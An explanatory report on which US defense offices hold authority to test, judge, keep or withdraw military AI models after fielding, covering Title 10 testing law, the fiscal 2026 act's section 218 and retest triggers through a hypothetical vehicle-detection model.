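# Who holds evaluation authority over military AI after fielding

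## Who tests a military AI system, and what powers make up evaluation authority?

The United States Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025, tests the systems it buys before fielding them, which means delivering them to military units for real use. Testing before fielding suits an AI model less well than a truck or a missile. A truck or missile from the factory closely resembles the one tested, but the office that buys an AI model can replace it many times after fielding, and each replacement may behave differently from the tested version.

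Evaluation authority over a military AI system consists of four powers: to demand evidence about how the system performs, to judge that evidence, to decide whether units keep using the system, and to restrict or withdraw it. In the United States, several offices share these powers, and an office that holds one often lacks the others.

A hypothetical Army program illustrates how the offices work together. The Army wants a model that scans drone video and draws a box around every vehicle, so that an analyst can check the boxes instead of watching hours of empty road. The program is important enough for the Pentagon's chief operational tester to oversee it.

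### From development to a unit in the field

Work starts in the program office, where a program manager is responsible for developing, buying and later updating the system. A contractor does most of the engineering. Its engineers train the model on many images in which people have already marked the vehicles, and correct its mistakes. This method is called supervised learning. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets out procedures for operational tests of AI, mainly covers supervised learning and excludes generative models.

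In developmental testing, engineers check that a system meets its technical specifications and use what they learn to fix the design. A government test team working with the program office does this for the vehicle finder. The team will want at least two numbers:

- precision = correct detections ÷ all detections
- recall = correct detections ÷ all vehicles actually present

If a set of desert images contains 100 vehicles, and the model draws 90 boxes of which 81 hold a vehicle, its precision is 81/90, or 90 percent, and its recall is 81/100, or 81 percent.

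According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because small changes in the input can alter the output and because the models are so large and opaque. A vision model may have hundreds of millions of parameters, few of which a tester can interpret.

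An operational test checks whether the system works in its mission when typical military users operate it in realistic conditions. The Army Test and Evaluation Command, which is separate from the program office, runs the vehicle finder's operational test. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), the contractor's employees may take part only to the extent that they would help operate or support the system on real missions. Ordinary drone crews and analysts therefore use the vehicle finder while an opposing force hides its trucks under nets. The testers judge how the whole unit performs, so a model with high recall can still fail if the analysts distrust the boxes it draws or cannot keep up with them.

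The testers also keep an independent test dataset of images that do not appear in the developer's data and that the developer never sees. Without it, a good score might mean only that the model had been trained on the same images. The buyer is still involved, because the program manager appoints a "trusted agent" who helps the testers identify the data.

In live-fire testing, testers attack a combat-ready system with the threats it is likely to meet, or fire a weapon at realistic targets, to measure survivability and lethality. The Department of Defense counts cyberattacks among these threats, and for AI systems its manual adds attacks on the model itself, such as poisoning its data or feeding it deceptive inputs. For example, an enemy could paint a tank so that a vehicle-detection model mistakes it for a shed.

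Because the program is under oversight, the Army cannot begin its operational test until the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (the test director) has approved the plan. After the test, the Army's testers and the test director's staff analyze the data separately. The test before full production is called the initial operational test. By law, a major program may not go beyond low-rate production until the test director has reported on that test to the Secretary of Defense and Congress. An acquisition official weighs the reports and approves the next step. The vehicle finder then goes to a brigade in Europe.

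### The offices and what each wants from a test

The program manager answers to that acquisition official, the milestone decision authority, for cost, schedule and performance. A test is useful to the manager if it finds faults early, while repairs are cheap, and its result lets the program go ahead. The manager must also find the money for testing, and so always has a reason to keep any new test after fielding small.

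Each service has its own test agency. The Army's is the Army Test and Evaluation Command, the Navy's is the Operational Test and Evaluation Force, and the Marine Corps has the Marine Corps Operational Test and Evaluation Activity. The Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation Center serves the Air Force and has also tested for the Space Force. A test agency reports directly to the chief of its service, outside the chain that buys the system, and aims for a test realistic enough to support a verdict. This separation is limited because the service chief who receives the verdict usually wants the equipment too.

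Combatant commands direct military operations in a region, as US European Command does, or for a function such as transport. Their commanders answer to the President through the Secretary of Defense, so the brigade in Europe fights under one chain of command and gets its equipment through another. A commander wants to know before the next operation whether the vehicle finder works in that theater and against that enemy. A commander short of analysts may well prefer an imperfect model now to a proven one next year.

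The test director works outside the military services, advises the Secretary of Defense and also reports to Congress. The director wants adequate tests and frank accounts of the results, whatever the effect on the schedule. The office oversees operational or live-fire testing only for programs on its oversight list. High cost puts a program on the list, but under the Department of Defense's instruction the director may also add one because Congress takes a strong interest in it or because it provides a critical capability. A cheap model can therefore come under oversight if the director notices it and adds it. The director has had far fewer people for this work since the Secretary cut the office's staff in 2025.

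The Chief Digital and AI Officer issues guidance and best practices for testing AI and works with the other offices on common test tools. The 2024 instruction and manual don't give this officer the power to judge a particular system. The officer reported to the Deputy Secretary of Defense until August 2025, when the Deputy Secretary moved the post under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) describes the change as "an effective demotion". But Andrew Mapes, then the office's acting principal deputy, argued in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the new position lets the office deliver AI faster.

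The same under secretary now oversees both the office and developmental testing, although delivering quickly and testing thoroughly are different aims. The office is also a supplier. It houses the Maven Smart System, a platform built by Palantir that combines intelligence feeds and helps users identify targets. On 13 November 2026 the Department announced that the office had become the Super Intelligence Office, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). Less than two weeks later, Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reported that Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who directs Maven, the Department's best-known AI platform.

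### Four powers in different hands

Suppose the contractor retrains the vehicle finder a year after fielding, and the program office sends the new version to the brigade. Each of the four powers now involves a practical question, and a different office may answer each one.

| Power | Question about the new version | Who can hold the power |
|---|---|---|
| Demand evidence | Does it need a test before the brigade relies on it? | Program office and test agency; test director, for programs on the oversight list |
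| Judge evidence | Is 81 percent recall enough for this mission? | Test agency; test director |
| Decide on continued use | Should the brigade keep using it? | Combatant command and its units; the service that supplies it |
| Restrict or withdraw | Who limits it to certain terrain, or takes it away? | Commander; program office; authorizing official |

The authorizing official in the last row accepts a system's cybersecurity risk and permits it to run on a network. The official can remove a model from use by ending that permission, without judging how well the model finds vehicles.

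Judging the evidence is only one part of evaluation authority, though it is the part people most readily mistake for the whole. A test agency can report that a new version is worse than the old one, but someone else must act on the report. The test director's reports likewise end in recommendations. The Department of Defense's manual requires test organizations to support ways to disengage a fielded system or return it to an earlier version when it performs badly, but it does not name the official who gives the order.

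The power to decide whether a unit uses a system and the power to withdraw it can also belong to different people. A commander in Europe may tell the brigade to ignore the boxes, but a unit in the Pacific with the same software will carry on as before. The program office can restore the old version everywhere at once, but its staff may not know that a unit is in an operation that depends on the new one.

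### Why fielding does not settle the matter

In the Air Force's traditional sequence, a system that failed its operational test went back to developmental testing, and one that passed was cleared for fielding. Testing and development ended later, often years later, when the system reached a milestone called full operational capability. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a chapter from a committee's study of the Department of the Air Force, says this sequence worked well for most weapons for some 70 years but concludes that it fails for AI. Deployed models will meet conditions absent from their training data, so someone has to keep monitoring, retraining and testing them.

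Retraining is the most obvious source of change. The brigade's analysts complain that the vehicle finder misses trucks under nets, and the contractor retrains it on pictures of netted trucks. It now finds them, but it may have become worse at telling tanks from farm machinery, and only a test on both old and new cases would reveal this. Training also involves chance, so separate runs on the same data can produce models that behave differently. Compressing a model to fit the small computer on a drone may change its behavior again. The National Academies committee expected that forward units with poor data links would probably need to retrain and retest some models in the field. Two brigades could then have different versions, neither quite the same as the one the test agency tested.

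Performance can also change when the model does not. This is called drift, and it happens when the data or conditions a model encounters differ from those it was trained on. Suppose the vehicle finder was trained on desert images and is now used in a European winter. In a snowy area with 100 vehicles, it marks 60 objects, 54 of which are vehicles. Precision is still 90 percent, but recall has fallen from 81 percent to 54 percent. The analysts will probably not notice, because nine in ten boxes still contain a vehicle and the 46 missed vehicles are unmarked. User complaints are therefore an unreliable way to detect this fault, and somebody has to compare the output with a fuller record of what was on the ground.

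Users also change things by finding new uses for a system. The Army tested the vehicle finder as an aid that shows an analyst where to look. If the brigade's planners begin adding up the boxes to estimate how many vehicles the enemy has left, their count will be about a tenth too low even in the desert, where recall is 81 percent and false boxes partly make up for the missed vehicles. In the snow, the count will be 40 percent too low. The old test result remains true, but it doesn't measure how accurately the system counts vehicles.

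Maven has spread in a similar way on a far larger scale. The official who runs the AI office said it had grown from intelligence operations into logistics, supply, force readiness and budgeting data (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). The same official said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). A budget office and a targeting cell need quite different evidence from a test, so a result that satisfies one is of little use to the other.

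The Department of Defense's instruction provides for continued testing through follow-on operational tests, which can examine a system after a modification, a loss of performance, or a change in environment, mission or threat. It calls for more of these tests for systems that evolve quickly, including AI. The program manager and the test agency together set the retest triggers, the conditions that call for another test.

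Those rules date from December 2024, after the National Academies committee had found that the Air Force lacked a standard, repeatable process for testing and sustaining AI. They also assume a program with a manager, a test strategy and an initial result for comparison, but AI is not always fielded through such a program. The few examples the committee knew of, including Project Maven, were capabilities that the Air Force had added to major programs after fielding, outside the usual acquisition process. One was added to the Distributed Common Ground System, the service's network for handling intelligence. In such cases, the host system may have passed its operational test years before the model existed.

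## How far does the testing law reach after a system is fielded?

Federal law requires an operational test of a major weapon before full production begins, but not another when the program office later changes the weapon or the model inside it. Most of the rules are in four sections of Title 10 of the US Code, which governs the armed forces. Section 139 sets out the test director's duties, section 4171 requires the initial operational test, section 4172 requires live-fire tests, and section 4231 governs the small production run that supplies units for testing.

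Congress wrote these rules to stop the services from buying bad weapons in bulk. It created the test director's post in 1983, after M16 rifles had malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Army's Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun had failed its tests, according to *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight. Congress added a live-fire testing requirement in 1986, after unrealistic trials of the Bradley armored vehicle. In both cases, it required testing to be complete before full production could begin.

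### The test that production must wait for

The size of a program largely determines whether the law requires an initial operational test. Under section 4201, which PolicyRisk annotates in *Major Defense Acquisition Programs*, a program is "major" if the Secretary of Defense designates it as such or expects it to cost more than $1 billion for research, development and testing, or more than $4.5 billion for procurement, in 2024 dollars. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, raised these thresholds from $300 million and $1.8 billion. The old figures were in 1990 dollars, so the real increase is smaller than it looks. The cost thresholds do not apply to automated information systems.

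Section 4171, as it stood in September 2026, bars a major program that buys a major weapon system from going beyond low-rate initial production until it has completed its initial operational test (PolicyRisk, *Operational Test and Evaluation of Defense Acquisition Programs*). The same rule applies to elements of the ballistic missile defense system and to parts of a program that the Department has designated as major subprograms. A computer simulation or a review of documents does not count as the test.

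The test director must approve the test plan and its funding in writing before testing starts. Afterwards the director reports whether the testing was adequate and whether the equipment "actually tested" proved effective and suitable for use in combat. The report goes to the Secretary, two under secretaries and the congressional defense committees. The Secretary may attach comments, but the committees must receive exactly the same report as the Secretary. The Department may not make the final decision to go beyond low-rate production until the committees have the report.

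The Department can approve full production even if the director's report finds a weapon unsuitable for combat, as long as the committees have received the report. This gives Congress a chance to object before the Department decides.

Because of the words "actually tested," the director's opinion covers only the AI model that was in the system during the test. It does not cover a replacement that the contractor trains a year later, but section 4171 does not cancel the old opinion when the model is replaced.

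Low-rate production also makes more sense for hardware than for software. Under section 4231 of Title 10, U.S. Code, it is normally the smallest run that can supply representative articles for operational tests, establish a production base and allow an orderly increase in output. The official who approves the start of system development also sets the quantity. If it exceeds 10 percent of the planned total, the Secretary must give Congress the reasons. The Army could therefore build 50 of a planned 500 vehicles without justifying the number to Congress. A trained model needs no such run because the Army can copy it to every drone it owns at almost no cost, so holding down production does little to limit how many units receive an untested model.

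### What remains after full production begins

Once a program enters full production, it has met the legal requirement for an initial test. Several other rules still apply, but most concern tests that a service has already chosen to hold.

| Rule in Title 10 | Who has the duty or power | Effect after full production begins |
|---|---|---|
| Complete an initial operational test (4171) | Secretary of Defense | None, because the program has already met the condition |
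| Approve operational test plans and report on the results (4171) | Test director | Applies if a service tests a major program again |
| Carry out live-fire tests of significant upgrades (4172) | Secretary of Defense | Applies before the upgrade goes beyond low-rate production |
| Send operational test results to the test director (139) | Service secretaries | Applies to every operational test they hold |
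| See records and send observers to tests (139) | Test director | Continues |
| Monitor, review, advise and recommend (139) | Test director | Continues, but nobody has to follow the advice |

The test director cannot order a new test. Section 139, in PolicyRisk's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, makes the director the "principal adviser" on operational testing, with duties to "monitor and review" tests, "provide guidance" and "make recommendations" on budgets. The only thing it lets the director "require" of the services is that observers be present at a test.

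Section 4171 also gives the director a veto over test plans. Operational testing of a major program "may not be conducted until" the director approves its plan, and because this clause does not mention the initial test, it appears to cover later ones too. The director can therefore block a poor test but has no power to make a service hold a better one. Before full production, the veto gives the director strong leverage, because the service needs the director's report and so has good reason to improve its plan. After full production, the service can keep using the system without holding the test.

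The director also cannot halt a system's use. If the Department decides to use a system operationally before the full-production decision, section 4171 requires the director to send the report to the Secretary and Congress "as soon as practicable after the decision" to use it. Congress thus foresaw that troops might rely on a weapon before the Department had finished judging it, but it gave the director no power to delay or suspend that use. The rule for safety problems is similar. The director must make sure that the program manager hears of them in time "for consideration in the acquisition decisionmaking process".

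The director can impose a retest indirectly. Section 139 allows the director to prescribe test policies "by authority of the Secretary of Defense". A policy on retesting can bind the services, but the Secretary can withdraw it.

The fiscal 2026 act amended section 139, but none of the amendments deals with a system already in use. The act gave the director access to the services' approved test plans, required the Secretary to request enough money for the office, and let the director hire help from federally funded research centers. It also put a new duty at the top of the director's list, to ensure that operational testing supports the objectives of the acquisition system.

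Among the older statutes, the live-fire testing law comes closest to a retest rule. Under section 4172 of the U.S. Code, an upgrade to a protected vehicle, aircraft or other weapon platform needs its own survivability test if the Secretary determines that it is likely to affect survivability significantly. An upgrade to a missile or major munition needs a lethality test on the same terms. The Secretary, not the test director, makes that determination, and may waive the test after certifying to Congress that it would be unreasonably expensive and impractical.

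The statute defines both kinds of test in terms of firing munitions. The Department of Defense's instruction also covers cyberattacks and threats that use AI, but an upgrade could meet the statute's requirements without being tested against either.

### How a program gets on the oversight list

The test director can extend section 4171's rules on plan approval and reporting to programs that are not major by cost, because for those rules a "major" program includes any program the director designates. The statute lists no criteria for designation and does not require the services' consent.

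The Department of Defense's instruction sets out how the director uses this power. The oversight list includes every program that meets the statutory definition of major. The director may also add programs that are costly, closely watched or critical, or that involve a "militarily significant change to an existing system." This last criterion gives the director a way to add an important AI upgrade. The services send their acquisition strategies and test concepts to help the director decide, and the director formally notifies them before adding a program. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering can also add programs to the list, but only for oversight of developmental testing.

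A designated program cannot start an operational test until the director approves the plan. Any decision to move the program beyond low-rate production must wait for the director's report. The separate duty to complete an initial operational test still applies only to programs that meet the ordinary definition of a major program, but the practical difference is small because the director has little to report on without a test.

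The director can also end a designation. POGO found that the office removed the Next Generation Squad Weapon from operational-test oversight in 2025. That program includes the XM7, the first wholly new standard rifle the Army has fielded since the M16 family. Members of Congress can ask the director to add a program, but at her confirmation hearing the nominee for the post declined to promise that she would keep honoring such requests.

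If the Army's hypothetical vehicle finder were off the list, the Army Test and Evaluation Command could still test it. The command would agree on the plan with the program office and send its report to the Army's chief of staff and the program manager. The test director would not approve the plan, and the defense committees would not receive a separate report on the results. Section 139 would still require the Secretary of the Army to send the director the results, and the director could also call for the records and send observers.

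Those rights are less useful when few people are available to use them. The list held 173 programs in 2025, and after that year's cuts the remaining staff had more work than they could handle, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency. A director whose staff cannot keep up with the listed programs is unlikely to look closely at the others.

### Pathways that change which tests the law demands

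An acquisition pathway is a set of procedures for developing and buying a system. The middle tier is a pathway for prototypes and equipment that the Department wants quickly. Congress created it in the fiscal 2016 act to deliver capabilities within two to five years, according to Federal News Network's *Here are key acquisition provisions in 2025 NDAA*. The fiscal 2025 act wrote the pathway into Title 10 and let a program keep developing new versions after fielding without restarting as a new program.

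Section 4201 excludes middle-tier programs from the definition of a major program, however much they cost, so the duty to complete an initial operational test does not apply to them. Some of the test director's staff told GAO that the services could use the middle tier to avoid certain operational and live-fire tests.

Department of Defense policy fills part of the gap with an operational demonstration. If a middle-tier program is to go straight into long-term use, testers must plan and run the demonstration as if it were an initial operational test. But the Department's instruction exempts middle-tier programs from its provision for follow-on tests, so the system can keep changing under the 2025 act without being subject to the usual form of retest.

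Software programs have moved further from the traditional model. The software pathway requires a first usable version within a year of the Department committing funds, and new capabilities at least once a year after that. The 2024 instruction still called for an initial operational test of software before full deployment. The fiscal 2026 act then excluded software-pathway programs from the definition of a major program and, in section 218, created an alternative test pathway.

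Section 218 applies to programs for software and certain associated hardware begun on or after 18 December 2025, and to any other program that the Secretary designates once the Department has issued guidance, which was due by mid-June 2026. A commentary in War on the Rocks described these programs as "given access to, although not guaranteed" the alternative. The act's wording suggests a firmer entitlement for new software, because the definition covers it without any designation and each program that meets the definition "shall be exempt" from "any milestone-specific operational test event", such as the initial test in section 4171.

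In exchange, a service's test organizations must write one strategy for each program that covers both developmental and operational testing. They also need a plan for collecting raw data from tests and real operations, with automated tools to spot performance trends and a process for independently checking the contractor's data "if needed". The service should also collect data continuously from fielded systems where practicable. The government owns the raw test data and must keep it available throughout the program's life.

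The test director receives unrestricted access to this data. For programs on the oversight list, the director must evaluate the data "across all phases of the program lifecycle" and identify weaknesses in the test strategy that put performance at risk. This duty to monitor a system after fielding is clearer than any in the older sections. But section 218 forbids the director from requiring a specific test plan or "any pre-approval of test and evaluation activities". The director can therefore see and report that a new version performs worse, but cannot require a particular test to find out why.

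What the law required for the vehicle finder would depend heavily on the start date. If the Army had begun it as a software program in January 2026, the law would not have required the test against hidden trucks, even if the program had been on the oversight list. The director could have tracked the model's recall each month in the Army's data, but only if the Army had collected the data needed to calculate it.

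### Three cases

#### An AI upgrade to a major aircraft program

Suppose the Air Force has a fighter in full production and adds a model that identifies enemy radars and recommends how to jam them. The fighter has already completed its initial operational test. The upgrade needs its own test only if it counts as a major program or a designated major subprogram. A new sensor suite might qualify by costing more than $1 billion to develop, but a retrained model almost certainly would not. If the Air Force ran the upgrade as a separate software program begun in 2026, section 218 would exempt it regardless of cost.

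The law could require live-fire testing before the upgrade is fielded. Better jamming may help the aircraft survive, so the Secretary could find that the upgrade significantly affects survivability. Testers would then have to consider how easily an enemy can attack the aircraft as well as how much damage it can take. Firing munitions at a fighter would still reveal more about damage to parts such as the fuel tanks than about how well the model recognizes a radar.

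The Air Force may decide to hold an operational test anyway. Because the fighter is a major program, the test director would have to approve the plan and report on the results, unless section 218 covered the upgrade. After fielding, no statute requires an operational test of the model, even when the contractor retrains it six months later.

#### A middle-tier drone

Suppose the Army uses the middle tier to buy a small reconnaissance drone with a model that follows vehicles on its own. The law requires no initial operational test before fielding. If the test director designates the program, the director must approve the plan for any operational test and report on the result. But the drone may never have a formal decision to leave low-rate production, which is the decision that would have to wait for the report.

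The live-fire rules depend on whether something is a major system, a missile or a munition, so the middle-tier exclusion does not by itself exempt a system from them. The survivability rule covers systems with features that protect their users in combat. A small drone with nobody aboard is unlikely to have any, though the Secretary could still designate it as covered. A drone that flies into its target and explodes might count as a missile or munition and need a lethality test.

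After fielding, no statute requires tests of new versions of the tracking model, except for live-fire tests when a drone covered by the live-fire rules gets a significant upgrade. The Army can replace the model repeatedly within the same program. If the Secretary had moved the drone to the alternative pathway in section 218, the Army would have to maintain its data strategy. The director could then also evaluate the data if the drone were on the oversight list, but neither activity is a test.

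#### A chatbot on a department-wide platform

The Department offers a commercial chatbot to all its staff through a shared platform. They use it to summarize documents, draft plans and answer questions about regulations. Section 4171 does not require an initial operational test of the chatbot, because it is not a weapon system. Its cost would not make it a major program either, because it is an automated information system.

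The test director would have some difficulty using designation to bring a chatbot platform under the testing law. Section 139 defines operational testing as a field test of "weapons, equipment, or munitions" to determine whether they are effective and suitable for use in combat. A chatbot that helps a headquarters plan an attack might fit this definition, but one that drafts travel orders would not, and the same platform may do both.

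If the chatbot belongs to a software program begun after 18 December 2025, section 218 exempts it from the initial test and calls for test and data strategies instead. The act assigns those strategies to "the Secretary of the military department concerned", acting through that service's testers. A platform that the Pentagon's central AI office runs for all the military departments belongs to none of them, and section 218 does not assign the strategies to anyone else.

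If the Department instead buys access to the chatbot as a service, its instruction requires operational testing only when the service affects troops' ability to carry out their missions. That testing would focus on cybersecurity and compatibility with other systems. This rule is policy, so the Department can change it without Congress.

The live-fire rules do not apply unless the Secretary specially designates the chatbot, which would be unusual for office software. None of the four sections requires an operational test when the supplier replaces the model behind the platform, even if every user receives the new version overnight. Section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 act separately covers the assessment of AI models.

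## Who decides that an updated model must be tested again?

No statute requires a service to hold a new operational test when it updates the model in a fielded system. Department policy leaves most of the decision to the program manager, who both writes the retest triggers and decides when a new version goes to users. The test agency advises on both, and the test director has some control over the testing if the program is on the oversight list.

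The main rules are in a Department of Defense instruction and three manuals that took effect on 9 December 2024. Instruction 5000.98 covers operational and live-fire testing in general. Manual 5000.101 applies it to AI, except generative models, and Manual 5000.96, *Operational and Live Fire Test and Evaluation of Software*, applies it to software. Manual 5000.100, *Test and Evaluation Master Plans and Test and Evaluation Strategies*, covers the test strategies that programs must write. The instruction cites the AI manual by the wrong number, 5000.97.

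A later manual, 5000.103, adds rules for cyber developmental testing of all the Department's systems (Jamison, 2026, *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual*). Section 218 of the fiscal 2026 act matters more for retesting because it overrides the test director's power to approve test strategies and plans for the software programs it covers.

### What the AI manual requires

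The program manager first writes a plan for the period after deployment. Under the Department of Defense's AI manual, the plan must include the criteria that will trigger operational tests, live-fire tests and reports on the fielded system's performance. The manager must also consider whether the program can keep collecting data to update the model as missions change, and must have a strategy for the risk that data from real operations will make the model behave badly.

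For the vehicle finder, the plan might call for a new test if recall falls below 85 percent or the brigade moves from forest to desert. The manual contains no such figure, so the Army would have to choose one. DoD's instruction gives two examples of triggers: the passage of time and a substantial change in the operational environment, such as a new mission. It favors "clear and quantifiable" triggers, which the manager must develop "in coordination with" the test agency. The agency should therefore have a chance to comment, but the instruction does not require its consent or explain how to settle a disagreement.

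The program also needs a test strategy, which sets out what it will test, when and with what funding. The program manager sets up an integrated test team, and they write the strategy together. The team includes the test agency, users, intelligence specialists and AI experts, plus someone from the test director's office if the program is on the oversight list. For an AI system, the strategy must include a plan to monitor for changes in the design or environment that may require more testing. It must also list the performance measures that testers will need to check again during operations because of new sensors, data or threats.

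Monitoring has to measure what the triggers depend on. If the monitoring plan tracks only overall recall, a trigger based on night-time recall will never fire. The AI manual puts the triggers in the manager's plan and the monitoring in the test strategy, but it does not require anyone to check that they match.

For each operational test, the test agency writes a more detailed plan. The plan must state when, how and how often the contractor trains the model, and which regression tests each round of training requires. A regression test checks whether a change has damaged something that worked before. The plan must also track versions of the model and its data, and explain how changes in performance relate to earlier tests. Without these records, the Army could not tell whether test results from 2026 still apply to the model its units have in 2027.

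After fielding, the test agency must help evaluate any change in the system's effectiveness, whether an update or drift caused it. It must enable timely detection of drift and support automated alerts and ways to return to an earlier version. The independent test dataset should also grow. If the Army collected its images before the brigade went to Europe, they may contain no snow, and a perfect score on them would not measure how well the system works in winter.

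### Who approves the documents

The Department of Defense's strategy manual and the instruction assign approval according to whether a program is on the oversight list.

| Document | Main author | Approver for a program on the list | Approver for other programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan for after deployment, with the retest triggers | Program manager | None named in the test rules | None named in the test rules |
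| Test strategy, with the monitoring plan | Integrated test team and program manager | Test director | Milestone decision authority |
| Operational test plan | Test agency | Test director | Whoever the test strategy names |

The program office must normally submit the strategy to the test director or the milestone decision authority (the manager's superior) at least 30 days before the decision it supports. No operational test may begin until the approver has accepted both the strategy and its projected funding. The Defense Acquisition University's guide *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)* likewise calls for approval within the service or agency that owns the program, and for further sign-off if the program is under Pentagon oversight.

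The first row of the table has a gap because neither the AI manual nor the instruction names an official who must approve the triggers. Other acquisition rules may require someone to approve the manager's plan as part of the system's support arrangements. The official who approves the test strategy, either the test director or the milestone decision authority, can close the gap by refusing to accept a strategy that omits the triggers. That official would then see the exact figure that requires a retest.

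Programs must update the strategy and have it approved again at each acquisition decision, and the strategy manual also calls for updates after major changes, including new capabilities. A routine retraining may not count as either, so a trigger that the director approved in 2026 could still apply to a model that the contractor has since retrained 20 times.

### How much testing a release needs

A test agency cannot put troops in the field for every small release, so the instruction and the software manual base the amount of independent testing on the risk. The integrated test team uses a "risk-based level of test assessment" to determine how much independent testing a decision needs and how much data the testers can take from earlier tests.

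The Department of Defense's strategy manual lists nine example factors for the team to consider, including the system's complexity, how closely the test environment resembles real operations, the adequacy of the contractor's own tests and how sensitive the system is to failure. The manual gives no scores or weights, so two teams could reach different answers about the same update. The list does not include how much the update changes the model's behavior, although a team may add it.

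The same team carries out a mission-based risk assessment, which starts from what the unit has to do and how the enemy might stop it. If the enemy usually moves at night, the team might treat missed vehicles in the dark as more serious than false detections in daylight, and devote more of the testing to night-time cases.

Under the Department of Defense's software manual, the leader of the development team decides when software moves into testing and production, and the program manager decides when to deploy it to users. The test agency decides the scope and type of operational test. It must also test independently if the data from development are not enough to show whether the system works in realistic conditions.

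Under DoD's instruction, the agency also decides whether the first version fit for fielding needs a full initial operational test or only an operational assessment, whose conclusions are preliminary. The test director must approve that decision for programs on the oversight list, unless section 218 covers them.

A release passes through several rounds of testing. The contractor's engineers run regression tests while they build it. The contractor may also run the next round if it owns the "software factory", the set of automated tools that builds and checks each version. The test agency runs the operational test just before deployment, and operators monitor the system once it is in use. The stages are separated by mandatory checks called control gates. The test strategy specifies the criteria for each gate and who makes each decision. A program can automate a gate so that it blocks any release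 with recall below a set figure until someone intervenes.

The software manual does not sort updates into classes, but in some cases the testing needed is fairly clear. A corrected spelling in a menu might need only the contractor's automated tests. A model retrained on netted trucks should also be run on the independent test dataset. A new infrared camera probably calls for a field test with real analysts, because it changes what they see on their screens. The manual requires the test strategy to address operational effectiveness for every release, but it also ties test objectives to risk and available resources. Testing can therefore range from a review of the contractor's results to weeks in the field.

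### An update that is better on average

Suppose the vehicle finder has improved since its first test and now finds 920 of the 1,000 vehicles in the Army's independent test dataset. The contractor trains an update that finds 940, but it finds only 78 of the dataset's 100 vehicles in the desert at night, down from 90.

| Test cases | Vehicles | Found by fielded version | Found by update | Change in recall |
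|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 920 (92%) | 940 (94%) | +2 points |
| Desert at night | 100 | 90 (90%) | 78 (78%) | −12 points |
| Everything else | 900 | 830 (92.2%) | 862 (95.8%) | +3.6 points |

Overall, the update misses 60 vehicles where the fielded version missed 80. In the desert at night, it misses 22 instead of 10.

The testers should ask whether the fall could be chance. Both versions saw the same 100 vehicles, so the useful evidence is the vehicles on which they disagree. Suppose the update missed 17 vehicles that the old version found, and found 5 that the old version missed, for a net loss of 12. If the two versions were equally good in these conditions, each of the 22 disagreements would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 17 to 5 would occur less than 2 percent of the time. But testers who compare 20 such conditions have a better than one in four chance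 of seeing a split that uneven in at least one of them, even if the update made nothing worse. The fall is therefore a good reason to collect more images of desert nights and test again.

Which version is better also depends on where a unit works. Let *s* be the share of a unit's vehicles that appear in the desert at night. The update then changes the unit's overall recall by:

0.036 × (1 − *s*) − 0.12 × *s*

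The first part is the gain elsewhere, and the second is the loss in the desert at night. They cancel out when the share *s* is about 23 percent. The share in the test dataset is 10 percent, so the update looks better. A unit with a share above 23 percent would find fewer vehicles after installing it.

#### Who would see the fall

The contractor would not see this result directly, because the testers withhold the dataset. The contractor's own regression tests might reveal the problem, but only if they include enough data from deserts at night and its engineers analyze that data separately. The program manager sees the contractor's results and whatever the test agency reports. Analysts in Europe do not look at desert scenes, and analysts elsewhere are unlikely to notice vehicles that the model misses.

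The test agency is best placed to find the problem. It has the dataset, and the Department of Defense's AI manual requires it to evaluate performance across the full range of operating conditions, so a single average is not enough. To find the problem, the agency would have to run this update against the dataset and sort the results by terrain and light, which the manual does not clearly require for every update. If the program is on the oversight list, the test director's representative on the integrated test team could ask for the same breakdown.

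#### Which trigger might catch it

Whether the fall leads to a retest depends on how the program manager wrote the triggers. The figures in this table are invented.

| Possible trigger | Would this update set it off? |
|---|---|
| Overall recall falls below 90 percent | No, because it rises to 94 percent |
| Recall in any listed condition falls by more than 5 points | Yes, if the list includes desert nights |
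| Two years have passed since the last operational test | Only if the date has come |
| A unit moves to a new environment | No, although a later move to the desert would |
| The contractor retrains the model | Yes, as every update would |

The last trigger covers every update, but it requires 12 tests a year if the contractor retrains the model monthly. That is realistic only if most of the tests are automated. A sensible plan would be to test each retrained model on the independent test dataset and require a field test when recall falls sharply in any important condition.

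#### Who could order a retest or release the update

If overall recall is the only trigger, no retest is required, and the program manager can release the update based on a two-point improvement. The test agency could still decide that the data are insufficient and run its own test, but it would need troops, time and money.

If the plan has a trigger for each main condition, the 12-point fall requires a retest. DoD's instruction requires the manager to make sure testing follows the approved strategy, so ignoring a trigger in that strategy would break the rules. For a program on the oversight list, skipping the test would arguably also be a deviation that only the test director can approve. For other programs, the milestone decision authority could order the manager to run the test.

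Even then, a poor test result might not hold up the update. The Department of Defense's software manual places the operational test before deployment to users, but describes the test as informing the program manager's decision. Testers cannot block an update for performing badly unless the strategy makes a good result a condition of release. An upgrade does need an interoperability certificate before fielding, but that concerns whether the system exchanges data properly with other systems.

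The manager could hold the update back, or release it everywhere with a warning about desert nights. The manager could also send it to units in Europe and leave the old version with units in the desert. Each unit would then have the better model for its conditions, but the Army would have to maintain and test two versions.

### Should the program office write its own triggers?

The program office that wants the update also writes the conditions for retesting the model. This is practical because the office already knows when the contractor plans to retrain, which images it used and which sensor is coming next, while an outside office would have to ask.

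The program office can also act quickly, and delay does harm. While the manager holds the update back to protect units in the desert, units elsewhere are using a model that finds 830 of 900 vehicles instead of one that finds 862. Meanwhile, the enemy may change how it hides its trucks. The manager has to budget for both updates and tests, so it makes some sense for the manager to weigh one against the other.

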